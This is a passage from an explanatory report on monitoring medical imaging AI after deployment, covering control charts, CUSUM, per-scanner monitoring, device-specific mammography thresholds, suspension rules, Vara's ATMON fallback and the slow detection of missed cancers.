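The count would reach 27 by chance in about one month in 350. A hospital with one chart could go decades without a false alarm, but a hospital with 20 should expect one about every year and a half. Luis and colleagues charted how often two commercial products reported each finding and got four alarms, including one for "unfolded aorta". They gave each chart a 5% chance of a false alarm and did not adjust for the number of charts, so some of the four may be due to chance. Neither supplier updated its product during the study, so the results show that the charts raise few alarms when the software is unchanged, but not whether they would detect a real fault.

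An alarm can also come from a change in the reports, such as a new radiologist's wording or a new labelling model, so staff should read a few of the disputed reports first.

### What the chart misses

Small, lasting changes are hard to see on a monthly chart. If the disagreement rate rises permanently from 3% to 4%, a typical month has 20 disagreements. The count reaches the alarm threshold of 27 in only about 7% of months, so the hospital would wait about 14 months, on average, for the alarm.

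A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, finds such changes sooner because it carries the excess forward:

new tally = old tally + this month's disagreements − 17.5, but never below 0

The 17.5 is halfway between the usual 15 disagreements a month and the 20 that the hospital wants to detect. In normal months the tally keeps falling back to 0. At 20 disagreements a month it grows by 2.5 on average, so an alarm set at a tally of 15 would sound after about six months. It would give no more false alarms than the monthly chart. Zamzmi and colleagues likewise found that CUSUM detected small, persistent drift quickly, while three-standard-error limits were suited to finding individual odd images.

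Pooling can also hide a sudden fault. Suppose the 500 cases come equally from four scanners and the rate rises to 8% on only one. The overall rate becomes 4.25%, below the 5.3% limit. A separate chart for each scanner would have a limit of 7.6% and would catch the fault in the first month about half the time. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulated several hospitals using a model that predicts how a breast tumour will respond to treatment. Monitoring each hospital separately scored 1.4% to 10.3% higher than pooled monitoring on a measure that rewards catching drift and penalises false alarms.

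If readers defer to the AI more over time, the disagreement rate can fall while the AI gets worse. At one of the two trusts studied by Luis and colleagues, the share of AI outputs that readers accepted rose from about 70% to a little over 80% across ten sessions. No single reader's trend was larger than chance could explain, and the study had no reference standard to show whether readers were right to accept more.

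A chart can also fail to show a slow decline if the hospital recalculates the usual rate every few months, because each new rate includes some of the decline. The hospital should keep the old baseline until someone has explained the change. It should also keep the images and AI outputs. Luis and colleagues could not analyse those from their second trust because the platform had deleted the records after 30 days.

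### From more sampling to suspension

Staff who have to decide what to do during an alarm may be tempted to wait another month. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting two levels in advance, one that starts an investigation and one that stops the AI. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* also calls for someone to be responsible for the decision. The Royal College of Radiologists leaves each department to set the levels, so they will depend on what the AI does and who checks its work.

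The mildest response is to review more cases. In the example with 40 disagreements, a radiologist could review all 40 and sort the AI's errors by scanner, software version and date. If 30 come from one scanner, the hospital has probably found the source. The AI can stay in use during the review, so patients keep any benefit it offers, as long as a radiologist still reads every scan.

If the AI still ranks scans well but its scores have shifted, a new threshold may be enough. The supplier usually has to provide the threshold and needs data to set it. In Scotland, the supplier used more than 16,000 examinations, 200 of them with cancer, and then asked for 35 more cancers because too few had come from the upgraded machines. Cases with cancer are needed to estimate how many cancers a new threshold would miss. The recall rate settles within weeks, but it is not enough to choose a threshold by,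 because raising the threshold always lowers the recall rate, whether or not more cancers are missed.

Recalibration doesn't always work. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one commercial AI to 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. The table compares a single threshold with one fitted to each machine, counting cancers found at screening or within the following year.

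| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One threshold for all** | | | |
| Mammograms flagged | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers flagged | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| **Own threshold** | | | |
| Mammograms flagged | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Cancers flagged | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

Even with a threshold set for the Philips machine, the AI missed eight of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. It may miss a larger share in practice, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms. They suggest that a programme may have to withdraw the AI from some machines. Such restricted use also suits a product that fails in one group of patients, such as children, but works for everyone else.

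It makes sense to suspend an AI tool when patients may be at risk and nobody knows why, or when the fault affects every machine. A hospital should require less evidence before stopping a tool if it would lose little by doing so. Turning off a triage tool, for example, returns scans to their ordinary order in the queue, so a suspicion is enough reason to stop. If an AI update caused the trouble, the hospital may be able to return to the previous version. Before switching the AI back on, it should repeat the tests it did before the first launch.

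Incident reporting comes last in this list but should not wait for the other steps. The college defines an adverse incident as any event that injured someone or nearly did, or that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. British hospitals can report these incidents to the regulator through its Yellow Card scheme. The college also keeps a register of which hospitals use which AI, so a department can warn others that have the same product.

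### Vara's automatic return to radiologists

Vara has automated the decision to stop using its autonomous mammogram reader at a site. According to Vara, its monitoring system, ATMON, tracks each site's threshold, mammography hardware, system health, daily performance, recall rate and cancer detection rate. If any of these goes outside its set limits, the site returns to full radiologist reading.

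The design's strengths are that it watches each site separately and can react to new hardware before anyone has missed a cancer. But this description comes from Vara, whose announcement does not give the limits, the number of false alarms or the time ATMON takes to detect a real fault. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* and MedTech Dive repeat the account and attribute it to the company. Vara also reports that regulators recognised its monitoring system when they approved an earlier use of the AI as an independent second reader, so they may have seen evidence that is not public.

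No independent evaluation of ATMON seems to have been published, but one would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could replay records from sites that had a known upgrade, like the one in Scotland, and count how many days ATMON took to react. They could then replay records from sites where nothing had changed and count the false alarms.

Returning to full reading also requires enough radiologists to do it. If a programme screens 100,000 women a year and the AI clears half of them, suspending the AI adds about 960 mammograms a week to the radiologists' reading list. A programme that had cut its staff to match the lighter workload would have to choose between delaying results and continuing to use an AI that might be unreliable.

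### Missed cancers take years to appear

A single site finds too few cancers for a falling detection rate to give a quick warning that an AI is clearing cancers. In PRAIM, the German study of Vara's AI described earlier, each site screened about 1,900 women a month and found cancer in about 12, going by the totals in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If the AI began to clear two of those 12, the site would find ten, which is well within the usual variation. A chart with three-standard-error limits would not trigger an alarm until the monthly count fell to one.

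Missed cancers come to light slowly. Kelly and colleagues followed 115,973 British women for 39 months, long enough to include their next screening three years later. Doctors diagnosed 2,001 cancers: 876 at the first screening, 336 between screenings and 789 at the next screening. The AI's sensitivity was 91% for cancers found at the first screening but 54% for all 2,001, although some of the later cancers were probably not yet visible on the first mammogram.

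*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the images the AI has cleared, because hospitals voluntarily report few problems with medical devices. For mammograms, the sample would have to be very large. In the earlier example, six of the 50,000 mammograms the AI cleared showed cancer, so a sample of 1,000 would contain a missed cancer only about one time in nine.

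A programme that waits for missed cancers before it suspends the AI could therefore keep wrongly clearing mammograms for years. It is safer to suspend it at early signs, such as a new machine or a sudden change in the share of mammograms that the AI clears, even though some of these suspensions will turn out to be unnecessary.
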